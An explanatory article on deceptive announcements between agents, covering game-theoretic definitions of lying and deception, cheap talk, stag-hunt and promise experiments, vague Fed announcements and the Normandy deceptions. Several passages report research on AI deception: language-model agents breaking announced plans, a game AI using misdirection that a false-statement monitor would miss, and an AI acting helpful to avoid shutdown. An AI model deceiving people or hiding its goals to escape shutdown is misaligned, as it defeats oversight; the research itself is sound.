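# Deceptive Policy Announcements Between Agents

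## What counts as a deceptive policy announcement?

A policy announcement is a message in which one agent tells another how it will act. Such a message can mislead. For example, a guard that can watch only one of two gates announces that it will patrol the north gate, but plans to patrol the south. An intruder hears the announcement, tries the south gate and is caught. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all proposed definitions that apply to a case like this. The definitions overlap but don't fully agree, and their differences matter in less clear-cut cases.

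Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. A *game* is a situation in which two or more agents make choices that jointly determine how well each of them does, and an agent's *payoff* is a number that records how well it does. Let the guard's payoff be 1 if it catches the intruder and 0 if it does not, and let the intruder's be the reverse. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent will do in each situation it may face. "Patrol the north gate" is a very simple policy, and "patrol the north gate, or the south gate in fog" is slightly longer. A *mixed* policy leaves the choice to chance, as when the guard tosses a coin every evening. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses one form for all of these, in which a policy gives the probability of each action, given what the agent has observed by the time it acts.

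A *best response* is a policy that earns an agent the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. Suppose the guard goes to the north gate with probability *q*. An intruder that knows *q* picks the less watched gate, so the guard catches it with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is smaller. The guard therefore does best with *q* = 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the intruder, so in equilibrium each chooses either gate with probability 1/2, and the guard catches the intruder half the time. If the intruder believes the false announcement, the guard catches it every time.

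The guard's announcement is *cheap talk*, meaning that the guard loses nothing by sending it, it binds no one, and the intruder cannot check it when it arrives. A *commitment* is a step that makes departing from the announced policy impossible or harmful to the guard, which might, for example, lock itself into the north tower for the night. *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reserves the phrase "policy commitment" for cases where one agent binds itself to a policy beforehand and the other reacts knowing what that policy is. Security research often assumes this kind of commitment. In an example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a defender that can patrol only one of two areas commits to a randomised patrol, and a poacher chooses where to strike in response. The poacher is responding to the defender's real policy, whereas the intruder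 has only the guard's word.

### Lying and deceiving

Joel Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. In Sobel's model, each message has an accepted meaning of the form "the truth is somewhere in this set", and the message is a lie if the truth, as the sender knows it, is outside the set. The message is true if the set contains the truth, and it is the whole truth if the set contains nothing else. These definitions don't depend on who is listening or on what anyone stands to gain. Sobel built the model for statements about facts, but notes that it is easy to adapt to statements about intentions by letting the accepted meanings refer to outcomes.

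Deception, by contrast, concerns what the recipient comes to believe. Roughly, a message deceives if it leaves the recipient further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. Write μ(·|*m*) for the recipient's beliefs after message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if there is an alternative message *n*, one that leaves the truth some positive probability, such that

μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ, with 0 ≤ *p* < 1,

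where ρ is a belief that gives the truth no weight at all. The beliefs after *m* are the beliefs after *n* diluted with falsehood. Suppose the guard plans to go south, and a wary intruder puts 30 per cent on a south patrol after hearing "north" and 60 per cent after hearing "south". The equation then holds with *p* = 1/2. Saying "north" deceives this intruder, even though it half suspects a trick. Sobel has a further term, *damage*, for a message that leaves the recipient with a lower payoff than another message would have.

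Lies that deceive no one are common. Sellers exaggerate, but buyers discount the exaggeration and don't end up with a wrong idea of the product. In the gate game at equilibrium, the intruder ignores whatever the guard says, so a guard that says "north" and goes south lies without deceiving the intruder.

An agent can deceive without lying. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which General Kongming waits in ambush on the worse of two escape routes and lights campfires there, which amounts to announcing truthfully where he is. The fleeing general Cao Cao expects a trick, concludes that the ambush must be on the other road, and takes the one with the campfires. A poker player who bets heavily on a weak hand also deceives without lying, since a bet has no accepted meaning to violate. AI systems can deceive this way too. *Ethical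 Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a deceptive game character that used misdirection (true statements and slanted framing) in 95.8 per cent of cases and fabrication in the rest. A monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed nearly all of this deception.

Philosophers do not all separate lying from deception as Sobel does. According to Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010), the standard philosophical definition of a lie also requires an intent to deceive, though several philosophers now reject that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists whether lying is always a form of deceiving as a question of definition. Ordinary usage gives Sobel some support. In a study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay that Sobel cites, people judged eight short stories that varied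 in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, and the speaker's belief mattered most. A promise does not describe the world in the usual way, so some doubt remains about whether it can be a lie. Marsili, in *Lying by promising*, argues that it can, and extends the traditional definition to insincere promises.

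### A definition for AI agents

It is contentious whether an AI agent has beliefs or intentions. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors got around this by defining both through behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
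- the target has a false belief about the proposition;
- the sender does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes something, in this sense, if it acts as though it had observed that the thing is true and would have acted differently had it observed that the thing is false. The intruder believed the guard was at the north gate. It went to the south gate, as it would have after seeing the guard at the north gate, and it would have gone north had it seen the guard at the south gate. Similarly, an agent intends an outcome if it chooses one policy over another to get that outcome, and would no longer mind switching if the outcome were guaranteed. The guard lied to get the intruder to try the south gate, since the guard would have been just as content with an honest announcement if the intruder had been certain to go there whatever it heard.

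An agent can deceive without words. In a small war game that Sahbane and colleagues use, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an enemy wants to attack only a weak army. A weak army would rather retreat than defend, but it cares more about avoiding an attack. Its best policy is to defend like a strong army, and the enemy's best policy is to attack only an army that retreats. These policies form an equilibrium in which the weak army always deceives the enemy.

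Unlike Sobel's definition, this one requires that the deceiver be able to change the recipient's decision. For example, an intruder may already think a north patrol is likely and plan to try the south gate regardless. A false announcement raises its confidence in a north patrol to 90 per cent, whereas an honest one would have lowered it to 60. Sobel's formula counts this as deception because the intruder ends up further from the truth. Ward and co-authors' definition does not, because an agent cannot intentionally cause a decision that it has no power to change. This narrower definition seems better suited to announcements that aim to profit from the response, but it treats beliefs as either held or not held, while Sobel's can account for small changes in confidence.

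Other AI researchers leave intention out of their definitions. Ward and colleagues, in their earlier paper, defined an *incentive* to deceive by comparing how the target behaves with how it would behave if it could see the truth. In their example, an AI system that may or may not share human goals always behaves helpfully, because a human would otherwise switch it off. If the human could observe the system's goals, they would switch it off whenever those goals were bad. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, applies the term "deception" to any signal that leads the receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. This definition is easier to apply because nobody has to establish why the system sent the signal, but an honest mistake that happens to benefit the system may count as deception.

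### Four things that look alike from outside

An observer who hears the guard announce "north" and later finds it at the south gate can't tell from this alone whether the announcement was deceptive. The guard may never have planned to go north, or it may have meant what it said and changed its mind at dusk, perhaps because the south gate began to look more tempting. If it changed its mind, the recipient loses just as much, but the guard didn't lie. Nor did it deceive anyone under Ward and co-authors' definition, since it believed its announcement when it made it.

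The announcement may also have been vague. "I will keep an eye on the north gate tonight" is consistent with glancing north once and spending the night in the south. In Sobel's terms, it is true but not the whole truth, and it still deceives if a plainer message would have left the intruder better informed. Sometimes the action fails, as when the guard sets out for the north gate, finds the path flooded, and ends up in the south. Starace and colleagues read Ward and co-authors' definition as excluding such accidents, and for software they also exclude errors and bugs.

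These cases differ mostly in what the sender plans to do when it makes the announcement, and that plan is normally hidden. Experimenters can sometimes record it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which are large language models set to choose actions and send messages in pursuit of a goal. In every round of a game, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. If the announcement contradicts the plan and the action follows the plan, the agent planned the deception. If the announcement matches the plan but the action does not, the agent dropped a sincere plan. In the remaining case, the agent plans to lie but then does what it announced. Agents broke between 0 and 98.6 per cent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

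The private plan is text that a model produced, so Shi and colleagues treat it as a self-report that may not reflect what drove the choice. Some agents may have had no such plan. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) grades the reasoning of models that broke their announcements. Its scale runs from agents that chose an action without any reference to having announced another, to agents that reasoned openly about using announcements to manipulate the others. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, found in guessing games and simulated stock trading that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without the mechanism an observer would suspect. Other tests in the same work, however, showed that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for deceiving it. A mismatch between an agent's announcement and its action is therefore evidence of deception,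 but weak evidence on its own.

### Announcing a plan and reporting a fact

When a guard says "I will patrol the north gate," its later actions determine whether the statement comes true. They can't change whether "The south gate is locked" was true when the guard said it. The guard can announce the patrol insincerely and still carry it out, or announce it sincerely and decide an hour later not to go. The recipient therefore has to judge what the guard will want to do when the time comes, which may be after the recipient has already responded.

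People seem to lie less about what they do than about what they know. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?*, had pairs of players decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Only one player in each pair knew whether the return was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate return, both would gain if both contributed, but each did better by holding back, so the informed player was tempted to persuade the other to contribute while contributing nothing. Some informed players could send a message about the return, and others a message about their own contribution. In theory, the subject of the message should have made no difference. At the intermediate return, players who talked about the return told the truth 20.6 per cent of the time, and players who talked about their contribution did so 41.1 per cent of the time.

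The experimenters then changed the wording from "I contribute" to "I have contributed", which players sent after making their choice. Free-riding at the intermediate return rose from 67 per cent to 83 per cent, close to the 86 per cent among players who talked about the return. The original wording had apparently restrained people because it resembled a promise, though most of those who announced their own action at that return still lied.

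### Who deceives whom

The *sender* makes the announcement, the *recipient* is the agent whose choice the sender wants to change, and a *third party* is any other agent the announcement affects. At the gates there are only a sender and a recipient, and the deception works against the recipient, as it did against Germany when the Allies stationed a fake army in the Thames Estuary and landed in Normandy.

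Sobel notes that with more agents, the definition of lying stays the same, but a message can deceive or damage only some of the others. Suppose the guard tells a shopkeeper inside the walls that it will patrol the north gate. The shopkeeper believes this and carts its stock away from the south gate. The intruder sees the carts and concludes that the south gate is unguarded, and the guard catches it there. The shopkeeper, who received the false message, is better off for believing it, while the intruder, a third party, bears the whole loss. This is deception for a coalition, even though the shopkeeper, a member of the coalition, did not know the real plan. It would also be deception for a coalition if the shopkeeper had known the real plan and moved the carts for show.

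## Why would anyone act on an announcement that costs nothing to make?

A guard can say "north" as easily as "south", but the recipient may still have a reason to act on the message. The message does not change anyone's payoff directly, but the recipient's response can. If the two agents want similar things, a recipient that acts on a false message makes a mistake that hurts the sender too, so the sender has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the conclusion of some economists that nobody should act on such messages and the opposite assumption that agents who can talk will always reach the equilibrium that suits them best.

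In one example, Susan and Roberto are leaving the same car park in separate cars and want to eat together. The town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing or less if they miss each other. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Roberto has reason to believe her. If she is going there, she wants him to know. If she is going somewhere else, she doesn't want him to think she is going to Eatery 2, because she would end up eating alone. Her message is *self-signalling*, which means that the sender wants the recipient to believe it if and only if it is true.

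Susan's announcement that she is going to Eatery 2 is also *self-committing*, meaning that if the recipient believes it, the sender wants to do what it said. Once Susan thinks that Roberto is on his way to Eatery 2, she has every reason to go there herself. Equivalently, the announced action and the recipient's best response to it form an equilibrium. The test applies only to announcements about the sender's own conduct, because a recipient's belief can change what the sender wants to do but can't change a fact such as whether the south gate is locked.

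Even here, the theory does not guarantee that talk will work. If Roberto ignores everything Susan says, she might as well talk at random, and if she does, he is right to ignore her. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in a case like Susan's. In their view, people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The results below depend on this assumption about how people listen wherever they predict that talk will succeed.

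### When interests conflict

The guard's announcement fails both tests. If the intruder believes "I will patrol the north gate", it goes south, so the guard then wants to go south too. The guard also wants the intruder to believe the announcement only when it is false.

The intruder gains nothing by doing the opposite of what a liar would want. The guard can still choose a gate by coin toss and catch the intruder half the time, and it would do worse after any message that showed which gate it was more likely to watch. So in equilibrium the guard is equally likely to be at either gate after every message, and no message reveals anything about its plan. The intruder's choice can't depend on the message either, because if hearing "north" made the intruder more likely to try the south gate, the guard would say "north" and wait in the south. In any game where one side's gain is the other's loss,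 a message that helped the recipient would hurt the sender, so the sender would stop sending it. A lie can still help the guard if the intruder reasons less carefully.

Cheap talk can also fail when interests only partly conflict. Farrell and Rabin describe a company that wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. Sally wants the demanding job either way because it pays better. If her ability is high, she and the company want the same thing, but she can't convince the company of her ability just by claiming it, because she would make the same claim if her ability were low.

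The *prisoner's dilemma* is the standard example for announcements about actions. Susan and Roberto now share a project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan says she will work hard. She wants Roberto to believe her whether or not she plans to do it, and she does better by slacking whether or not he believes her. Roberto also does better by slacking, even if he trusts her completely.

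### The stag hunt

The harder cases are announcements that pass one test and fail the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann published the best-known example in 1990, and Farrell and Rabin retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch rabbits alone. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
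|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria. Hunting stag together yields more but is risky. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from hunting rabbits. She should hunt stag only if *p* is above 7/8.

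Artemis now announces that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, since she wants to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to do so. But even if Artemis is cautious and plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because having the rabbits to herself gets her 8 instead of 7. A cautious Artemis would therefore make the same promise as a bold one, so Calliope learns only that Artemis wants her to hunt stag, which she already knew. If she was less than 7/8 sure that Artemis would hunt stag, the promise should not make her any surer. Aumann concluded that even an agreement to hunt stag gives the players no information about what either will do.

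Farrell had replied to this argument in 1988, before Aumann's article came out. He found it compelling if Artemis chooses her action before her message, but much less clear if she speaks first. If she has not yet decided and expects Calliope to believe her, she gets 9 from keeping her word and 8 from breaking it. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would in practice do much to help the hunters coordinate. The payoffs alone don't determine which side is right, because each side's conclusion is correct if the players expect it to be.

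Two groups of experimenters tested the argument on students. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), 252 people in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The payoffs were ten times those in the table, except that in some versions the lone stag hunter got 10 or 50 points instead of nothing. One player in each pair completed a slip reading "I intend to play" with either A (cautious) or B (risky), and then both players chose an action. In some sessions nobody sent a message, and in others the sender had to choose an action before filling in the slip.

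Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had students in Manchester play two games over computer terminals, with both players announcing their intentions at the same time. In both games, players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risk, and a lone risk-taker got nothing. In the first game, the cautious choice gave 800 points whatever the other player did, so a cautious player had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second, which had the structure of Aumann's game, a cautious player got 700 points if the other was also cautious and 900 if the other took the risk.

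| Experiment | Both took the risk, no messages (per cent) | Both took the risk, with messages (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Charness: sender announces, then chooses | 16 | 86 |
| Charness: sender chooses, then announces | 13 | 38 |
| Clark and colleagues: no reason to mislead | 2 | 70 |
| Clark and colleagues: Aumann's structure | 5.5 | 18.5 |

The Barcelona results go against Aumann when the sender speaks first. Senders announced the risky choice 95 per cent of the time and followed through on 94 per cent of those announcements, so recipients were right to trust them. The size of the loss for a player who took the risk alone hardly mattered.

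When senders chose first, they still announced the risky choice 82 per cent of the time, but only 84 of those 147 announcements were true. Two of the six groups took the risk almost always, two quickly gave it up, and two never settled on either choice. Charness suggests that having already chosen makes the temptation to mislead easier to see, although the order should make no difference to a player who thinks only about payoffs. Similarly, free-riding rose when Serra-Garcia and colleagues changed "I contribute" to "I have contributed".

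The Manchester results give Aumann more support. In the game where players had no reason to mislead each other, pairs who had both announced the risky choice carried it out 137 times out of 148. In Aumann's game, they did so only 32 times out of 130. Players made much the same announcements in both games, so the difference was in whether they followed through. Given how others behaved in Aumann's game, a player earned most by announcing the risky choice and then making the safe one.

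The payoffs can't explain why similar games turned out so differently in the two cities, because when Charness reran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with a single sender, 101 of 120 pairs took the risk together. It may have mattered that both players sent messages in Manchester, that they used computers instead of handwritten slips, or that the students expected different things of one another. Aumann seems to have been right that a motive to mislead weakens an agreement, since Clark and colleagues changed little else between their two games. But both experiments contradict his stronger claim that the announcement conveys nothing, since messages made the risky choice more common even in Manchester.

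Credible messages did not guarantee a good outcome either. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which a cautious player got 900 points if the other player was also cautious and only 700 otherwise, which gave players a positive reason to tell the truth. They mostly did, but they announced the risky choice less than half the time. Pairs who agreed to play safe nearly always did so, and many players used credible messages to settle on the worse of the two equilibria.

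### Vague announcements

Susan's message names one of a few restaurants, but a sender often has a finer choice, such as how large a number to announce. A limited conflict of interest then makes exact messages useless, though rough ones can still be informative. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved this for a sender that knows a number and a recipient that must act on it. In their equilibria, the sender reports only which of several ranges contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

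*Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) gives an example with a bank regulator. The regulator's preferred level of bank risk, *m*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the regulator knows it. A bank chooses its actual risk, *y*, and prefers a slightly higher level than the regulator does, *m* + *b*. Each side's payoff falls with the square of the distance between *y* and its own ideal.

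If the regulator announces *m* exactly, the bank adds *b*. The regulator foresees this and announces *m* − *b*, the bank anticipates that and adds 2*b*, and so on without end. No exact announcement is credible, even though both sides would gain from some communication.

Now suppose the regulator can say only "low", "medium" or "high". A bank that hears one of these words assumes that *m* is in the middle of the corresponding range and adds *b*. For the regulator to be honest, it must be indifferent between two neighbouring words when *m* falls exactly on the boundary between them. If the boundaries are *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, this requires

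*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) − 4*b*,

which means that each range must be 4*b* shorter than the one below it. With *b* = 1/24, "low" covers 0 to 1/2, "medium" covers 1/2 to 5/6, and "high" covers 5/6 to 1. A regulator with *m* = 0.6 says "medium", and the bank chooses a risk of about 0.71. The regulator would prefer 0.6, but if it said "low" the bank would choose about 0.29, which is much worse. It would like to tell a small lie, and the three words allow only large ones.

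The regulator can convey less as the conflict grows. Two ranges are possible only if the upper one still has some length after it is shortened by 4*b*, so *b* must be below 1/4. Otherwise, only babbling remains. At *b* = 1/24, at most three ranges fit.

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied this idea to announcements about future policy by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In the model, as Conlon describes it in *Can the government talk cheap?*, the Fed has a target *T* for the exchange rate, which the public does not know, and a target of zero for the interest rate, both on an adjusted scale. There are two periods, and the Fed's only tool is the money supply in the second. More money moves the exchange rate towards *T* but moves the interest rate away from its target, so the Fed plans to compromise on a money supply of *T*/2. But the exchange rate in the first period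 depends on what people expect, and the Fed would like them to expect a money supply of *T*. A Fed with target *T* therefore wants the public to believe that its target is 2*T*. Announcing the larger money supply would not be self-committing, because the Fed would still prefer *T*/2 in the second period.

Ranges solve the problem here too, but they must widen quickly because the Fed's wish to exaggerate grows with the target. The boundaries follow the rule *a*ᵢ₊₁ = 6*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁. If targets run up to 35, for example, the Fed can credibly say "0 to 1", "1 to 6" or "6 to 35", with matching ranges below zero. If the target is 4, the Fed wants the public to believe it is 8. When the Fed truthfully says "1 to 6", the public guesses 3.5. If it instead says "6 to 35", the public guesses 20.5, much further from 8. Because a Fed that wants to lie "has to tell big lies, rather than small ones", as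 Stein puts it, the Fed does better here by telling the truth.

Conlon objects that nothing stops the Fed from inventing a new range. The regulator in Haubrich's example could do the same by announcing "5/12 to 5/6" instead of "medium". A bank that took this at face value would lower its risk from 17/24 to 16/24, which suits a regulator with *m* = 0.6 better. The bank would soon learn to discount such announcements, the regulator would distort them further, and the endless chain would start again. The ranges survive only if a small change in wording either has no effect or causes a large jump in what the bank believes. One bank might react that way, but Haubrich notes that the jumps would tend to average out across many different banks. Conlon's objection is weaker when the recipient chooses between a few separate options, like restaurants or gates, because the sender then has nothing to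 fine-tune.

Central banks may also be vague for reasons other than misleading people. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of three decades of announcements, in which markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) attribute deliberate imprecision to a gap between how uncertain a central bank is and how uncertain the public thinks it is. Their model largely fits the Fed's internal documents and newspaper coverage. So although Stein's model predicts vague announcements, they are weak evidence for it. If Stein's model is right, though, demands for more openness may achieve little. Haubrich expects videotaping the Fed's meetings would only produce vague videotapes unless something also brought the two sides' interests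 closer or bound the Fed to its word.

### Promises

The agents in these models care only about their payoffs in the game, but many people also dislike breaking their word, which can make a promise believable when the payoffs alone would not. To test whether this dislike explained the Barcelona results, Charness had some students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same written slips. Senders announced cooperation 71 times out of 90 but cooperated in only 7 of those cases, so writing an intention down was clearly not enough to bind them.

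Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found a much larger effect in a different game. Player A can stay out, which gives each player $5, or join. If A joins, player B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always gives B $10, and it gives A $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. Before A decides, B can send A a free-form message. If B cares only about money, a promise to roll fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, and A should stay out. In the experiment, many Bs promised to roll, and these promises greatly increased cooperation.

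Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of letting others down relative to what they expect. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to a roll. A then expects about 10τ dollars, and a B who takes the money suffers guilt of γ × 10τ, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B prefers to roll if

14 − 10γτ < 10,

or γτ > 0.4. A B with γ = 0.5 rolls only if τ is above 0.8. If a promise raises τ from 0.6 to 0.9, this B goes from taking the money to rolling. In effect, guilt makes the promise self-committing, since A's belief in it gives B a reason to keep it. The promise is still not self-signalling, because a B without much sense of guilt would gladly make it too.

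To test this, the experimenters paid players for accurate guesses about each other's choices and beliefs. Bs who thought A expected a roll were more likely to roll, as the theory predicts. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, points out that the intention to roll could instead cause the belief. People who intend to roll, perhaps because they value keeping a promise for its own sake, may assume that others expect it of them.

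Vanberg separated the two explanations with 192 students in Jena, who faced nearly the same choice in euros. Pairs of students chatted before learning which of them would decide. The experimenter then gave half of the deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know about it. Partners who had received a promise from somebody else therefore expected just as much as those who had received one from the decider.

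Promises appeared in 79 per cent of the messages. Deciders who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled 73 per cent of the time. Those who had made a promise but were switched to a partner who had received one from someone else rolled 54 per cent of the time, about the same as the 52 per cent among deciders who had promised nothing and kept their partner. Both groups of promisers had similar beliefs about what their partners expected, so they should have rolled about equally often if guilt over disappointed expectations fully explained their choices. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own promises. The results would also fit a narrower kind of guilt, which people feel only about expectations they have raised themselves.

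Fear of what the experimenters might think does not seem to be the reason. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the 2006 experiment under a double-blind procedure, meant to remove any influence from an onlooker, produced results statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Most promisers in Jena kept their word, while hardly any senders in the Barcelona prisoner's dilemma did, perhaps because cheating was less tempting in Jena. Keeping a promise to roll cost a decider in Jena 4 of 14 euros. In Barcelona, a sender who cooperated gave up 30 of 120 points if the recipient also cooperated and 60 of 70 if not, and recipients seldom cooperated. It may also have mattered that the Jena students made their promises in conversation, while the Barcelona students only marked a letter on a printed slip. Neither experiment varied the gain from cheating on its own, so it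 remains unclear how large that gain can be before people break their promises.

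## How can a false announcement mislead a recipient who knows it may be false?

When the sender's and recipient's interests are directly opposed, a recipient that reasons perfectly ignores messages that take no resources to send. Yet generals and poker players often mislead opponents who have good reason to distrust them. Economists explain this in several ways. In some explanations, part of the audience reasons badly. In others, everyone is rational, but misdirection uses up resources or the recipient can't tell what kind of sender it faces. Two of the explanations were developed to account for the best-known case, the Allied invasion of France in June 1944.

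### The invasion of Normandy

The Pas de Calais, the stretch of French coast opposite Dover, was the obvious place for the Allies to land. According to HistoryNet, the Channel is narrowest there, so ships would have had the shortest trip and fighters based in Britain could have spent more time over the beaches. The Germans therefore put their strongest fixed defences there, backed by the Fifteenth Army and most of their armoured divisions in France. The Allies chose Normandy instead, partly because the Germans were sure to consider it an unlikely target.

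They also set out to keep the German troops where they were. Donovan's *Strategic Deception* (2002) describes more than 35 linked plans that suggested attacks on Norway, the Balkans and other places. The most elaborate, Operation Fortitude, was meant to make the Germans expect an invasion of Norway first. Once the build-up in southern England became too large to hide, it was meant to direct their attention to the Pas de Calais. After troops landed in Normandy, it was meant to persuade the Germans that this landing was the diversion.

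In Scotland, Colonel R. M. MacLeod ran a largely fictitious Fourth Army from Edinburgh Castle. His radio operators exchanged scripted messages in a simple cipher and over time simulated a force of more than 250,000 people. In south-east England, the Allies invented an army group and put a real and famous general, George Patton, in command. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) lists the group's equipment, which included plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. Real troops held manoeuvres nearby. Hendricks and McAfee's slides on the same work also describe dummy paratroopers that played recorded gunfire, and aluminium foil that planes dropped to confuse German radar.

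Double agents supplied the rest of the deception. *What's the Context* (2014), a history published by the British government, names Juan Pujol (Garbo) and Roman Czerniawski (Brutus), who sent Germany reports from imaginary networks of agents on the instructions of MI5, the British security service. A committee decided which true information such agents could pass on to keep the Germans' trust. According to Thames & Hudson's *Garbo, MI5's Most Extraordinary Double Agent*, Garbo warned the Germans of the landings just before they began, but too late to make any military difference. In the days afterward, he reported that the landings were a distraction and claimed that 75 divisions had gathered in England, which implied that many had yet to cross. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* uses the original document to show that his German handler passed this on to the high command.

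Nineteen German divisions stayed at the Pas de Calais after the invasion of Normandy began. Donovan concludes that the deception left Hitler almost unable to make decisions for weeks. Much of the deception took few resources, but some of it took more. Even after the landings, Allied planes dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

It is hard to say how much of this the Allies achieved by deception. Hitler and his commander in the west already expected an invasion of France to take the shortest route, so many of the troops might have stayed near Calais in any case. The period after 6 June is better evidence, because the Germans could by then see a large army coming ashore and still held troops back to meet a second one that did not exist. As Donovan notes, the Germans' agent reports, radio intercepts and aerial photographs all supported the story of a second army. A recipient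 that suspects a lie will look for confirmation elsewhere, and the Allies had arranged for the Germans to find it.

### How many believers does a lie need?

The two-gates game, with the attacker now making the announcement, shows what deception requires of the recipient. The attacker gets 1 for striking an unguarded gate and 0 for striking a guarded one, so it can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a coin to choose a gate.

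Suppose the attacker announces one site and always strikes the other. A share *p* of defenders are *believers*, who guard the announced site. The others are *sophisticated*, meaning they work out what the attacker gains by the announcement and guard the other site. The attacker wins only against believers, so its expected payoff is *p*, and lying is better than choosing a site by coin toss only if *p* is above 1/2. The attacker gets 0.7 if 70 per cent of defenders are believers, but only 0.4 if 40 per cent are.

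This depends on how the other defenders think. An attacker can exploit habitual distrust as easily as habitual trust. If the remaining 60 per cent habitually do the opposite of whatever they hear, the attacker can announce its real target, strike it, and win 60 per cent of the time. General Kongming won this way when he lit campfires at the site of his own ambush.

The example also assumes that sophisticated defenders know they are facing a liar. In practice, some senders tell the truth, which helps the liars.

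### Crawford's model

Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2001; journal version 2003) builds this uncertainty into a model of the Normandy landings. An attacker announces a target, then attacker and defender choose sites at the same time. The table gives the attacker's payoff, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| | Defender guards Normandy | Defender guards Calais |
|---|---|---|
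| Attacker lands at Calais | *a* | 0 |
| Attacker lands in Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number *a* is greater than 1 because an unopposed landing would be easier at Calais. Consider first what happens if both sides are fully rational, so that the announcement conveys nothing. Let the attacker land at Calais with probability *q*. A defender that guards Normandy expects to lose *aq*, and one that guards Calais expects to lose 1 − *q*. The attacker does best when the defender can't gain by favouring either site, so

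*aq* = 1 − *q*, which gives *q* = 1/(1 + *a*).

With *a* = 1.4, a value Crawford uses, the attacker lands at Calais about 42 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 0.58. Calais is the better site, but the attacker lands there less than half the time because the defender guards it about 58 per cent of the time.

Crawford then adds players who reason only a few steps ahead, whom he calls *mortal*. The simplest attacker tells the truth, and the simplest defender believes it. A slightly cleverer attacker lies to exploit the believer, and a slightly cleverer defender assumes the opposite of what the attacker says. The next attacker foresees this and tells the truth, and so on. However many steps they take, mortal attackers either lie or tell the truth, and mortal defenders either believe the message or invert it. All the mortal attackers land at Calais. Those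 who try to outguess the defender are sure they have succeeded, so they choose Calais because it is the bigger prize.

The model also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each type is but not which type they face. Suppose attackers are 60 per cent liars, 20 per cent truth-tellers and 20 per cent sophisticated, and defenders are 45 per cent believers, 15 per cent inverters and 40 per cent sophisticated. In equilibrium, a sophisticated attacker announces Calais and lands in Normandy, as the Allies did.

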